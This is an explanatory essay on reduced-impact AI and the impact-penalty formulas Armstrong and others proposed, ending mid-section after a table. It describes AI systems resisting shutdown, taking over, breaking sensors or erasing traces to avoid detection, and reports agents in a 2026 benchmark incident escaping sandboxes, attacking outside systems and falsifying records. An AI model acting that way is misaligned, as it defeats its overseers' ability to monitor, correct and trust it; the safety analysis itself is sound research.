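# Reduced-impact AI: Stuart Armstrong's proposal and other alternatives to friendly AI

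## Why look for an alternative to giving an AI human values?

Reduced-impact AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that carries out a task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, put forward the idea from 2012 onward. He offered it as an alternative to friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals reliably include human values. A friendly AI would be better, but nobody knows how to write those values in a form a machine could use. Armstrong thought an AI with a crude goal might still be safe if it also had a strong reason to leave everything else alone. Other researchers have looked for other ways around this problem, such as AIs that only answer questions or that let people correct them.

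### Goals and maximisers

The worry behind all of these proposals starts from a simple model of a machine with a goal. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) describes an ideal decision system that begins with a list of possible outcomes and a list of available actions. The system also needs a utility function, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number, and an estimate of how likely each outcome is after each action. The expected utility of an action is then the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

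EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* runs over the outcomes, P is probability and U is the utility function. In Yudkowsky's example, someone must decide whether to give penicillin to a sick sister. Suppose, for illustration, that her survival counts as 1 and her death as 0, and that she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she does not. Giving the drug then has an expected utility of 0.9, and withholding it 0.3. A maximiser, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, gives the drug. Penicillin itself has no utility in this calculation and matters only because it raises her chance of survival.

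Most of the experiments on reduced impact come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, which uses slightly different terms. A *state* is the situation at a given moment. The agent takes an *action*, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that plays the role of utility but is given step by step. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward over time as high as possible, usually counting later rewards for less than earlier ones. For a spam filter, the state might be the contents of an inbox, an action might be moving one message to the junk folder, and the reward might be a point for each piece of spam that disappears.

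A maximiser gives no weight to anything its utility function leaves out. It will choose a plan that scores slightly higher than another even if that plan ruins something the function does not mention. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, illustrate this with three harmless-looking goals: "make paperclips", "filter spam in this account" and "cure this person's cancer". A weak AI would probably pursue them as intended, by improving a factory, sorting messages, or searching for compounds that attack cancer cells. A very powerful AI could pursue the same goals by seizing the resources of the Earth and then of other planets, shutting down the internet, or killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body.

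In all of these cases, the goal stayed the same and the machine never malfunctioned. The destructive plans had always scored well, but the weak AI had no means of carrying them out. This makes the problem hard to test for, because a weak system can behave well even with a goal that would be lethal in a strong one.

This property is not limited to a few unlucky goals, because some intermediate aims help with almost any goal. More money, energy and computing power give an agent more options, so an agent with almost any goal has a reason to gather them. An agent usually can't achieve its goal if it is switched off, so it also has a reason to prevent that. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, a machine told to fetch the coffee can't do so if it is dead. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro called such tendencies "basic AI drives" in 2008, and the usual name for the general claim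 is instrumental convergence. Even a modest goal may not escape this. Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) describes a paperclip-making AI that fills the universe either with paperclips or with better and better ways of counting those it already has.

The maximiser is an idealisation, and nobody builds today's language models by writing down a utility function, but behaviour resembling the drives has now been seen in practice. In August 2026 researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined an incident in OpenAI's own tests on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which some tasks accidentally had no legitimate solution. More than 1,200 AI agents set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating. Hundreds of them broke out of their test environments, attacked outside systems and falsified the records of their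 actions. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, observed that the agents worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful, though they had no specific plan that required it. This is close to what the theory predicts, even though the agents' goal was only to pass a test.

### What friendly AI asks for

The natural fix is to add a safety condition to the goal, so that the AI must cure the cancer without killing anyone. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that a more powerful AI needs more of these conditions. It must also not imprison people, make them unhappy, reduce their freedom, or do any of the other harm it has become able to do. They describe friendly AI as roughly the attempt to spell out these conditions in as much detail as possible.

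Yudkowsky's best-known argument that a partial list will not do is a story in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It involves no AI, only an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building with his mother trapped inside. The Pump does not take instructions in English, so he identifies her with a photograph and asks for her distance from the centre of the building to increase. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, which satisfies the request. The Pump also has a regret button and steers away from any future in which the owner presses it, and in the story a burning beam crushes him before he can.

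If he forbids explosions, his mother may instead fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each rule he adds excludes a bad outcome he has thought of, but the device can still produce others. He would never consider blowing up the building himself, because he can foresee that his mother would die and he cares about that. The Pump doesn't care, so he is trying to make up for this by recording his verdict on every possible course of events. He also cares about more than her survival. He would prefer that she not be burned or traumatised, he would sacrifice the family dog for her but would rather not, and he would not trade another person's life for hers. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

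Language models have since become fairly good at predicting what people would mind, and some readers have taken the essay as a failed prediction that machines never would. Yudkowsky rejected this reading in a note he added in May 2024. He wrote that the essay is about how much has to go into what an AI *wants*, not what it can understand or predict. A superintelligence could know that the man wants his mother alive and have no motive to act on it. This seems right, but the progress of language models does change the problem somewhat. If a machine already contains a good model of human judgement, the remaining task is to make that model govern its choices, and it is unclear how much easier this is than writing the values out from scratch.

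In *Complexity of value* (2016), Yudkowsky claims that an AI would need a large amount of data in its preferences to do right without further data from humans, and that no short piece of code would be an acceptable substitute. The philosophical evidence for this is mostly the variety of things that people seem to value for their own sakes. The twentieth-century moral philosopher William Frankena made a list of such things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* ranks among the most comprehensive. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fair distribution, achievement, freedom, adventure and the esteem of others. Attempts to reduce such a list to one item, usually happiness, tend to leave out something that most people would miss.

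The length of the list matters because, Yudkowsky thinks, a nearly complete list would not produce a future that was nearly as good. In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) he considers a superintelligence that gives people everything they want for themselves except control over their own lives, which is the plot of Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands". He thinks the result could be worse than death. The Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* describes a future that respects every value except novelty, in which people replay a single best experience for ever. It compares this to dialling a phone number with one wrong digit, which does not connect the caller to somebody 90% similar to the friend he wanted.

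This is the weaker part of the case. The phone number analogy assumes the point at issue, that values behave like digits. When Yudkowsky published the argument at length in 2011, as *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, one early reader objected that even an agent that didn't value novelty for its own sake would keep exploring, because exploring is useful, and so would not settle into endless repetition. Another complained that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man, since hardly anyone still proposed trivially simple goals. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a milder claim that is easily confused with his, that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of what the best ones would, and that many wonderful-looking futures fall far short. One can accept that and still doubt that a single omission leads to catastrophe. For AI safety, though, it is enough that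 some omissions would be disastrous and that nobody can tell beforehand which ones.

### Knowing that one does not know

In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Yudkowsky argues that people predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, and that they do the same with machines, where it does not work. He cites an experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, who told people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. When the subjects answered questions about the stories or retold them, they slipped into treating the computer like a person with limited attention. Someone who imagines an AI this way will assume it has ordinary decency without noticing that no one gave it any.

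The chapter's main technical example is a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. He suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and gestures, then using the result to set the goals of more capable machines. Yudkowsky replied that the trained recogniser might respond just as strongly to a microscopic picture of a smile. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work as intended. Once it is strong enough, it can cover the galaxy in tiny smiling faces, and by then its makers may be unable to change it. Hibbard disputed the analogy behind this argument and had replaced the proposal by 2004. Still, the example follows the same pattern as the paperclip and cancer cases, in which a goal passes every test until the machine's abilities go beyond what the tests covered.

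Yudkowsky did not give up on friendly AI because of these difficulties. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), the short version of his longer paper, he says the problem can be solved, though not simply, and recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and inherit them. He therefore differs from Armstrong less sharply than he would if he wanted programmers to write a complete list of values. But whether programmers write the values in or the AI learns them, friendly AI still requires that the AI have the correct values, and that they govern its behavior, before it becomes powerful.

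Yudkowsky also remarks, in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, that the deadly mistake is to believe wrongly that one has built a friendly AI, and that not knowing how to build one isn't deadly in itself. He compares the task to civil engineering, where an engineer designs one bridge that she understands, with a margin of safety, and doesn't have to predict how much weight an arbitrary structure will bear. Both remarks leave room for a builder who admits to not knowing how to give an AI human values and looks for a design that doesn't need them, though Yudkowsky doesn't draw this conclusion himself.

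Researchers have pursued four main alternatives. The first is to limit the AI's effects, so that it does its task and otherwise leaves the world much as it would have been. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "domesticity". The second is to limit how hard the AI optimises. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from a set of good actions instead of taking the best one. The third is to limit the AI's role, as with an oracle, which is only meant to answer questions. The fourth is corrigibility, which means that the AI lets people correct it, retrain it or shut it down, even if its goal turns out to be wrong.

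Armstrong has worked on more than one of these. *Recent AI control brainstorming by Stuart Armstrong*, from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, credits him with ideas on oracles, reduced impact, and a technique that became part of the research on corrigibility. Reduced impact appealed to him partly because the condition is short. Armstrong and Levinstein keep the simple goal and subtract a penalty that grows with the AI's effect on the world, so that a very powerful system would make a few more paperclips or kill a few cancer cells and then stop. They acknowledge that "effect on the world" is hard to define, because every action changes something, and the changes spread.

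In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong hoped that reduced-impact AI would give people time to correct errors and perfect their security systems. They might even "bootstrap our way to friendly AI" from a first design that was not friendly. He did not present reduced impact as a permanent replacement for friendly AI.

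## How does Armstrong's proposal measure impact?

No AI can avoid having some effect, so Armstrong proposed measuring an AI's impact as the difference between two futures it predicts, one in which it runs and one in which it never started. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, he reached this idea by considering the dangerous case of an ordinary superintelligent AI, whose motivation would be the most important fact anyone could know about the future. The motivation of a reduced-impact AI, by contrast, should hardly matter, and a world without that AI should look much the same. The hard part is turning "much the same" into a number, and Armstrong tried several ways between 2012 and 2015.

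### A goal minus a penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI this utility function:

U = u − μR

Here *u* is the active goal, *R* is the impact penalty, and μ (mu) is the penalty weight, which sets how much the penalty counts against the goal.

The goal *u* needs an upper limit, and the AI should be able to get close to it easily. Without a limit, an AI that makes paperclips could make up for any penalty by making more of them. Armstrong's 2012 example was an AI that gains utility from each paperclip up to the thousandth and none from any after that. Armstrong's *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013) uses a simpler goal, worth 1 if there is at least one paperclip and 0 otherwise. The penalty *R* needs no upper limit, because a larger penalty can only make a plan less attractive.

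Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped Armstrong with the 2012 post, explained in the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact* why the limit on *u* matters. The AI can always do nothing, which scores 0. If *u* can't exceed 1, no plan with an expected penalty above 1 can beat doing nothing. The designers therefore need a measure that reliably gives disasters a penalty above 1, but gives at least one useful plan a penalty smaller than its gain in *u*. Christiano thought this fairly easy for an AI sealed in a box for an hour, but was more doubtful about the general-purpose version that Armstrong wanted.

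The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate the trade-off. The plans are based on the three options in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*: do nothing, make a paperclip or two, or optimise the universe. Taking over has a slightly higher *u* than making two paperclips because it lets the AI be more certain that the paperclips exist.

| Plan | u | R | U if μ = 0.01 | U if μ = 1 | U if μ = 100 |
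|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make two paperclips | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.9499 | 0.94 | −0.05 |
| Take over the world | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.099 | −89.001 |

The AI takes over if the weight μ is 0.01, makes two paperclips if it is 1, and does nothing if it is 100. Making two paperclips scores higher than doing nothing when 0.95 − 0.01μ > 0, so μ must be below 95. It scores higher than taking over when 0.95 − 0.01μ > 0.999 − 0.9μ, so μ must be above about 0.055. Any weight between those two values leads the AI to make two paperclips, as intended.

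That range is wide only because the invented penalty for two paperclips is one-ninetieth of the penalty for taking over. If the paperclips had an *R* of 0.5, the weight μ would have to lie between about 0.12 and 1.9. Real designers wouldn't know any of these numbers in advance, so choosing μ is itself a problem.

There may be no suitable weight μ if *u* has no limit. Suppose that, in the same example, *u* is the number of paperclips and taking over yields 10³⁰ of them. No weight then makes the modest plan the best option, because it beats doing nothing only if μ is below 200 and beats taking over only if μ is above 10³⁰.

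Some of the definitions of *R* that follow don't fully fit this description, because they make *R* a difference between two probabilities, which can't be more than 1. The total penalty then can't be more than μ, so an AI that has already pushed *R* close to 1 would lose almost nothing by doing further damage. Those definitions can still work, but only by deterring the AI from starting a disastrous plan, because they won't restrain it much afterwards.

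### The world without the AI

The comparison needs a baseline, and Armstrong chose the world in which the AI never starts. He thought it was "asking for trouble" to have a working AI imagine this world. The AI knows that it is running, so it would have to invent a reason why it was not. It might suppose that its builders ran out of money or that a war stopped the project, and either story would involve many other differences. Armstrong instead made the AI's activation depend on a random event, so that the two cases differ only in how that event turns out.

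*The mathematics of reduced impact* describes a master AI that can only write the source code for a second AI, the disciple. The code travels down a wire to a random event, X. If X = 1, the code arrives intact and the disciple works in an open factory. If X = 0, the event erases the code and there is no disciple. The master chooses what to write by comparing its predictions for X = 1 and X = 0.

The 2013 version puts both AIs in a box, along with enough machinery to build paperclips or take over the universe. The master has half an hour to write its code. A random process then sets X to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and if X = 1 the disciple receives the code and starts work. An hour after the experiment began, an antimatter bomb destroys everything in the box. A large cloud of antimatter gas surrounds the box and moves chaotically, meaning that tiny differences in how it starts soon grow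 into large, unpredictable ones.

The bomb and the gas are there to erase small differences, not to contain the disciple, which Armstrong assumed could easily escape. Making a paperclip moves some atoms, which then move others. Once the explosion has destroyed the paperclip and the gas has scrambled what is left, an AI that can't solve the chaotic equations can no longer use the paperclip to predict anything. A disciple that makes one paperclip and stays in the box therefore has no predictable effect on the later world, while one that leaves before the explosion and colonises the galaxy has an enormous effect.

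The penalty in this version covers only the later world, which Armstrong calls F. It might include everything from two hours after the start onwards. For each possible world *w*, with *w*F standing for the part of it that lies in F, the penalty is

R(w) = |P(wF | X = 1) − P(wF | X = 0)|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, not its direction. The total penalty is a weighted sum of these differences across all possible worlds.

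One reader noticed that information about whether the AI had made the paperclip might survive the explosion. If people found out, they might do more AI research, so the disciple would have a reason to break any sensors watching it. Armstrong replied that, for now, he was assuming nobody watched. Another reader suggested using a single AI that imagined a resistor in its own place. Armstrong liked the simplicity, but thought it was harder to specify how the past might have gone differently than to specify two outcomes of a future event.

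By November 2013 Armstrong had adopted a single AI after all and dropped the antimatter. In his *Reduced impact AI* (2013), X is the signal that switches the AI on, perhaps an electron travelling down a wire, which has a tiny chance of failing to arrive. The AI works in a private room, and an hour later its mind is thoroughly overwritten and the room is vigorously shaken. Armstrong and Levinstein use nearly the same arrangement, but their signal passes through an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it. They write X for the signal getting through and ¬X ("not X") for it being blocked.

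X can be almost certain without invalidating the comparison. The probability of rain tomorrow given that a coin lands heads does not depend on how often the coin lands heads, and the probability of a particular future given ¬X likewise does not depend on how likely ¬X is. The blocked signal only has to be possible, since a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. A high probability of X suits the designers, who presumably built the AI to use it. The box is now meant to hide whether the AI is on, so that the AI's mere existence doesn't change what people do.

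The simpler arrangement has some drawbacks. The master AI made its choice before X happened and didn't know the result, whereas an AI that X has switched on can work out that X occurred. Armstrong therefore had to forbid it from reasoning from its own existence, since it could otherwise dismiss ¬X as impossible. Also, if the signal didn't get through, the designers would probably try again, and the "world without the AI" would then contain the same AI a few minutes later. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this problem and mention possible fixes, but don't work them out.

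In this arrangement, the world without the AI need not be a good one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) places Armstrong and Levinstein's work among methods that penalise departures from a baseline, often one where the agent takes no action. These methods use the baseline to measure change, not to judge how well the agent has done. If a war would have broken out without the AI, an AI that prevents it has had a large impact.

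### Judging effects in advance

Armstrong's measures of impact use what the AI expects to happen, not what later happens. Armstrong and Levinstein explain why with the example of a close election. On the morning of the vote, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter and serves apricots instead of biscuits. Partly because of this, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins by that one vote. Serving apricots changed who governs, but it would be odd to call it a high-impact act, because any number of small events could have changed such a close result and nobody could have known which candidate the apricots would help.

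When the AI makes its prediction beforehand, the breakfast has no measured impact. If it gives Alice a 50% chance of winning whether or not it makes breakfast, the difference is zero, even if the apricots later decide the election. If the AI planned to rig the count instead, it might put her chance at 99%, and the difference would be 0.49.

In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong specifies that the AI must estimate the probability of each outcome with X, then without X, and only then subtract. The order of these steps affects the result. Suppose the AI knows that switching it on will shift a hurricane somewhere, but has no idea where. If it directly estimated how different the two worlds would be, it would conclude that they differ greatly. But its forecast for any particular town is almost the same in both cases, so subtracting the forecasts gives a difference close to zero.

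This distinction is easy to lose when rewriting the measures in other notation. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest measuring impact as the expected difference between a list of features of the actual world and the same features of the baseline world. But two separate tosses of a fair coin give different results half the time, even though the chance of heads is identical. An AI that compares uncertain features this way will find an impact even when it has changed nothing it could predict.

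Measuring impact by the AI's own predictions makes the design more cautious if the AI turns out to be cleverer than its designers thought. A cleverer AI will foresee more consequences of every action, so its penalties will rise and doing nothing will look better. Suppose the weight in the earlier example is 10, and a cleverer AI calculates that making two paperclips has an *R* of 0.2 instead of 0.01. The plan's score drops from 0.85 to −1.05, so the AI does nothing. Armstrong regarded this as a great security feature.

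An AI that is poor at prediction will also assign little impact to a disaster it can't foresee. Naiff and Goel point out that every real agent will work from an imperfect model of the world, and that its idea of low impact might drift from the human one as it learns. They also warn that an agent could gain by altering its own model so that its plans look harmless.

Yudkowsky worried instead that an AI penalised for changing the world might seize control of it to cancel out the butterfly effects of its own existence. The strength of that objection depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Even with a baseline settled, someone still has to specify which differences from it count.

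### Twenty billion questions

Coarse graining treats possible worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen list of variables, so that their probabilities with and without the AI can be compared. Comparing the probability of each complete world directly doesn't work, because a full description of a world includes whether the signal got through. Every complete world therefore has a probability of zero given at least one of X and ¬X.

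In 2012 Armstrong called this approach "twenty (million) questions". His variables included the GDP of every country, the sewage pumped through every city, the price of tickets to travelling circuses, the pesticides used on strawberries, and the number of funny cat pictures people look at each minute. By 2015 the number of variables had grown to billions. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The hope is that an AI can't take over the world without disturbing some of these variables, even though they aren't meant to be important in themselves.

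For any world *w*, let V_w be the list of values that all the variables take. Two worlds belong to the same cell if their lists match. The penalty is then the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any cell:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The AI only estimates how likely each combination of values is, so nobody has to measure the billions of variables. The variables don't need perfect definitions either. The designers could define the Shanghai figures as whatever signal comes down a certain wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry noise, but it would do so with or without the AI, so the comparison would still work. The designers do have to leave out variables tied directly to X, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. They can include a whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to notice.

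This formula has a problem when there are many cells. Suppose there are only a thousand variables and that, without the AI, each is equally likely to be high or low, independently of the others. There are then 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cells, each with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. If the AI forces one variable to be high, half the cells become impossible and the other half become twice as likely, but no cell's probability changes by more than about 10⁻³⁰¹. The formula therefore gives a penalty of practically zero to an AI that has taken complete control of a variable. Adding more variables, which is meant to make the measure safer, makes this problem worse.

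The 2012 version avoids this defect by adding up the differences over all the cells instead of taking the largest. In the same example, the sum is 1. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of their formula could also work, and one seems necessary.

Adding up the differences still leaves out how far a variable has moved. If the probabilities are the same, a small shift in a country's GDP into the next cell counts as much as a fall to zero. Taylor (2016), a research agenda from MIRI, mentions earth mover's distance as one way to compare the predictions. This method treats each prediction as a heap of soil and calculates the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of soil moved times the distance. A collapse in GDP then counts as a larger impact than a small dip.

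Armstrong didn't think coarse graining was foolproof. An AI powerful enough to control the world could set every variable to the value it would have had anyway. The penalty for changing the variables therefore has to be large enough to deter the AI from the early steps of a takeover, when it can't yet hide its effects. An AI might also tamper with the instruments it uses to track GDP or cat pictures. And the list of variables might put worlds that people would consider very different in the same cell, or separate worlds that people would consider the same.

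A more natural-looking list of variables doesn't solve this. Someone might choose the positions of large objects, such as mountains and planets, to avoid judging what matters to people. Naiff and Goel repeat a later argument of Armstrong's against this. Suppose an AI realises that it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be a trivial change compared with moving that much mass. Whoever chooses and weights the variables therefore has to know at least something about what people care about.

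Taylor also points out that the measure doesn't distinguish side effects from benefits. An AI that builds someone a house while trying to have little impact might lock the owner out, because living there would change the owner's life and career and affect the local economy. Armstrong's answer was to use an output channel to exempt certain effects from the penalty.

### How much it matters that the AI is on

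Another approach is to measure how much learning that the AI was on would change someone's expectations. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong compares this news with everything else the AI knows. If the AI has reduced impact, the rest of its information should tell it far more about the future than this news does. He found this hard to make precise. The name of the next American president seems more important than the name of a plant in Armstrong's back garden, but the two facts would be equally informative to an AI that kept track of every particle. The plant disturbs the particles around it, and within eight minutes even the atoms in the sun are in different places from where they would have been.

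Armstrong had more hope for a variation on this, which compares the importance of different facts. In a normal year, the name of the next president matters more than whether some complicated pattern of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. If an AI plans to take over that year, the election may never happen, and the weakness in the human mind becomes very useful. A penalty on changes in the relative importance of facts would force an AI planning a takeover to rely only on facts that were going to matter anyway, each in proportion to how much it would have mattered. Armstrong thought this would be immensely difficult even for a superintelligence, but he had no clear way to measure importance.

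Armstrong and Levinstein measure it with utility functions. They take a large set 𝒰 of utility functions, which need not include the AI's own goal, and a large set ℱ of facts that could be true whether or not the AI is on. The penalty is

R = max over u′ in 𝒰 and S ⊂ ℱ of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

Here E(u′ | S, X) is the expected value of the utility function u′ for someone who knows the facts in S and also knows that the AI is on. The formula uses the utility function and the set of facts for which X makes the greatest difference. Suppose one function measures the area of the world's forests on a scale from 0 to 1. If its expected value is 0.6 both with and without the AI, it adds nothing to the penalty. If the AI intends to cover the land with factories, the expected value might drop to 0.1, and *R* would then be at least 0.5.

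This approach requires less than friendly AI does, since nobody has to find the one correct utility function. The set only needs to contain enough functions that a harmful plan would noticeably affect at least one of them. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI, or another superintelligence, could choose a class of functions likely to include everything humans may care about. The designers would then add others in case something was missing, and would have to remove any function that assigns value directly to the AI being on or off.

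Building a set of functions that covers everything people care about is still difficult, and someone also has to put the functions on a common scale. Multiplying a function by a thousand doesn't change its ranking of outcomes, but it makes its contribution to *R* a thousand times larger, so one badly scaled function could stop the AI from doing anything. Because *R* depends only on the size of the difference, it would also penalize an AI that doubled the area of forest. Armstrong intended this, since rewarding improvements would require specifying which changes were improvements.

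### Leaving no trace

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider a person who may have lived in nineteenth-century London, but of whom no record remains. If no evidence available today could show whether this person existed, they probably had very little impact. An AI might have low impact in the same sense if nobody could later tell that it had ever been on.

*Reduced impact AI* uses an imaginary, much more powerful version of the AI as the investigator, because a human would be too easy to fool and a dangerous AI might leave no humans alive. The investigator examines a slice of the future, such as everything that exists fifty years from now, and tries to work out whether the AI was ever on. The real AI can't run this investigator, so it can only estimate what the investigator would conclude, much as a student can guess whether an expert could solve a problem.

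Let S now stand for all the information in that slice, and B for what was known about the world beforehand. The evidence that the AI was on is the likelihood ratio

P(S | X, B) / P(S | ¬X, B)

A ratio of 1 means that the slice is equally likely either way, so it provides no evidence. The AI tries to keep its own estimate of the average ratio as low as it can.

For example, suppose the slice can contain only one of two records, each equally likely without the AI. If the AI doesn't change those chances, the ratio is 1. If it makes one of the records 90% likely, the ratio will be 1.8 nine times out of ten and 0.2 otherwise, which averages 1.64. When the AI's estimates are consistent, the average can't fall below 1, and it equals 1 only when the AI has left no trace.

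Armstrong blurs the slice somewhat by adding noise to the positions and speeds of the particles. Without noise, if physics is deterministic, a perfect investigator with perfect data could reconstruct the past exactly and would always find the AI. One reader worried that the amount of noise would have to be exactly right, because too much would hide a takeover and too little would make every action detectable. Armstrong thought a wide range of noise levels would work, since what an AI had done inside a closed room would be very hard to detect after fifty years even with little noise, and a takeover would be obvious even with a lot of it, if only because people would have recorded it and broadcast messages about it.

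Armstrong and Levinstein also consider what to do if an ideal investigator could always find the AI. They imagine giving the investigator a random sample of the data and gradually enlarging it. A tiny sample would reveal an AI that had transformed the planet, because it would leave traces nearly everywhere, while a discreet AI would escape notice until the sample was much larger. They write ρ (rho) for the fraction of the data in the sample, and define *R* as the smallest ρ at which the investigator would expect a likelihood ratio above 10 in either direction.

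As printed, this definition penalizes large impacts less than small ones. Suppose a takeover can be detected from a millionth of the data, while detecting a few extra paperclips takes 40% of it. The takeover then gets an *R* of 0.000001 and the paperclips get 0.4, so the AI would prefer the takeover. Using 1/ρ instead would fix this, with a penalty of a million for the takeover and 2.5 for the paperclips. The formulas were sketches that nobody had yet tried to run.

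A more serious difficulty is that an AI can leave no trace either by doing little or by cleaning up afterwards. A reader of *Reduced impact AI* suggested that an AI might run amok for forty-nine years and spend the fiftieth putting everything back. Armstrong replied that it would have to rebuild all the art and engineering that people would have produced, create new people with false memories, and catch up with the light that had already left the Earth, all well enough to deceive an intelligence greater than its own. The reader then asked whether dust from a shattered comet might hide the Earth from the rest of the universe in the meantime, which Armstrong called an interesting thought. He also proposed making the slice thicker, to cover everything between fifty and sixty years ahead.

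Armstrong's reply makes a complete cover-up look very unlikely, but the measure still gives the AI a reason to hide what it does. Ordinary safety work depends on logs, recordings and people who notice when something is wrong. An AI under this penalty would prefer that none of these could reveal it had been on.

### Comparing the shapes of two futures

All of these methods require somebody to choose variables, utility functions or a slice of the future. The remaining approach tries to avoid such choices by comparing the two sets of predictions without looking at what they are about. If the AI is off, or has little impact, the future could go in many directions, so the probabilities will be widely spread. If a powerful AI is working towards a goal, the probabilities should be concentrated on futures that achieve that goal. In 2012 Armstrong suggested comparing the averages, the spread, and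 the number and shape of the peaks. He also proposed reweighting both sets of predictions in the same way, for example by favouring simpler worlds, and checking that they still looked alike.

Armstrong and Levinstein point out that a statistical description of this kind gives very little insight into what the AI is doing. The AI might produce predictions with the right average, spread and peaks while devoting the actual world entirely to its goal. They hope that a sufficiently detailed description would prevent this, but don't provide one. The results also depend on how one measures the distance between two worlds, since calculating the spread requires distances.

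A tempting shortcut is to use a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The best known is Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much extra information someone needs, on average, if they expect one distribution and the other is true. For the world without the AI compared with the world with it, the formula is

D = Σ P(w | ¬X) × log[ P(w | ¬X) / P(w | X) ]

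The sum runs over all possible worlds, including those in which the gas blocked the signal. These worlds have some probability given ¬X but zero probability given X, so the fraction inside the logarithm divides by zero and the total becomes infinite. The penalty is infinite whether the AI sits idle, makes two paperclips or takes over, so the measure can't help to choose between these actions.

In 2012 Armstrong tried to get around this by comparing the lengths of descriptions. If the AI has little impact, a description of the future with it should need only a short addition to describe the future without it. But the shortest description of the future with the AI might be the AI's source code plus the fact that X = 1, which would not help an observer judge whether that future is safe. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using a class of measures called bounded Bregman divergences, which are always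 finite, but leave open whether these would work.

A useful measure must distinguish between plans as well as be finite. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities is always finite, but it equals 1 whenever the two distributions have no worlds in common, so here it would again treat every plan alike. The sum of the *squared* differences, one of the bounded Bregman divergences, can distinguish between plans even then. When no world appears on both sides, it equals the sum of the squared probabilities with the AI plus the same sum without it, and each sum is larger when probability is concentrated on fewer worlds. If the future with the AI is spread evenly over a thousand worlds, the first sum is 0.001, and if the AI has forced a single outcome, it is 1. That matches the idea that a powerful AI narrows the future. But the first sum would also be 0.001 for an AI that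 took over and left a thousand equally likely versions of its preferred world.

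## How could a reduced-impact AI do useful work?

An AI that does something valuable usually changes the world a great deal, so a penalty on large changes can rule out success as well as disaster. *Reduced impact AI* illustrates this with a comet heading for the Earth. Governments have built a giant laser on the moon that could vaporise the comet, but they lack the data to aim it, so they ask a superintelligent AI for the coordinates. Whether the planet survives depends entirely on the AI's answer, so a correct answer would have a huge impact by any sensible measure.

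Small successes can also have large effects if people notice them. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that news that the AI had done something might spread and influence AI research, economic policy and philosophy. The AI could still do jobs that nobody would notice. For example, if a constant stream of paperclips already flows through its room and the records are sloppy, it could add a few more. Anyone who wants the AI to do more has to weaken the penalty or exempt particular effects from it.

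### Turning down the penalty

The obvious method is to start with a penalty weight μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it in steps until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this is safe, because nobody knows the right value of μ or how big the steps should be. The AI might do nothing for a million steps, and the next step might skip the safe values of μ and reach a dangerous one. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) notes that people often tune impact penalties this way in practice, and that any fixed step size carries the same risk.

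Smaller steps would solve this if there were always a safe setting to find, but there may not be one. Suppose a modest plan has a *u* of 0.5 and an *R* of 0.4, while a takeover has a *u* of 1 and an *R* of 0.6. These invented numbers give the following values of U = u − μR:

| Plan | μ = 2 | μ = 1.7 | μ = 1.6 | μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest plan | −0.3 | −0.18 | −0.14 | 0.1 |
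| Take over | −0.2 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

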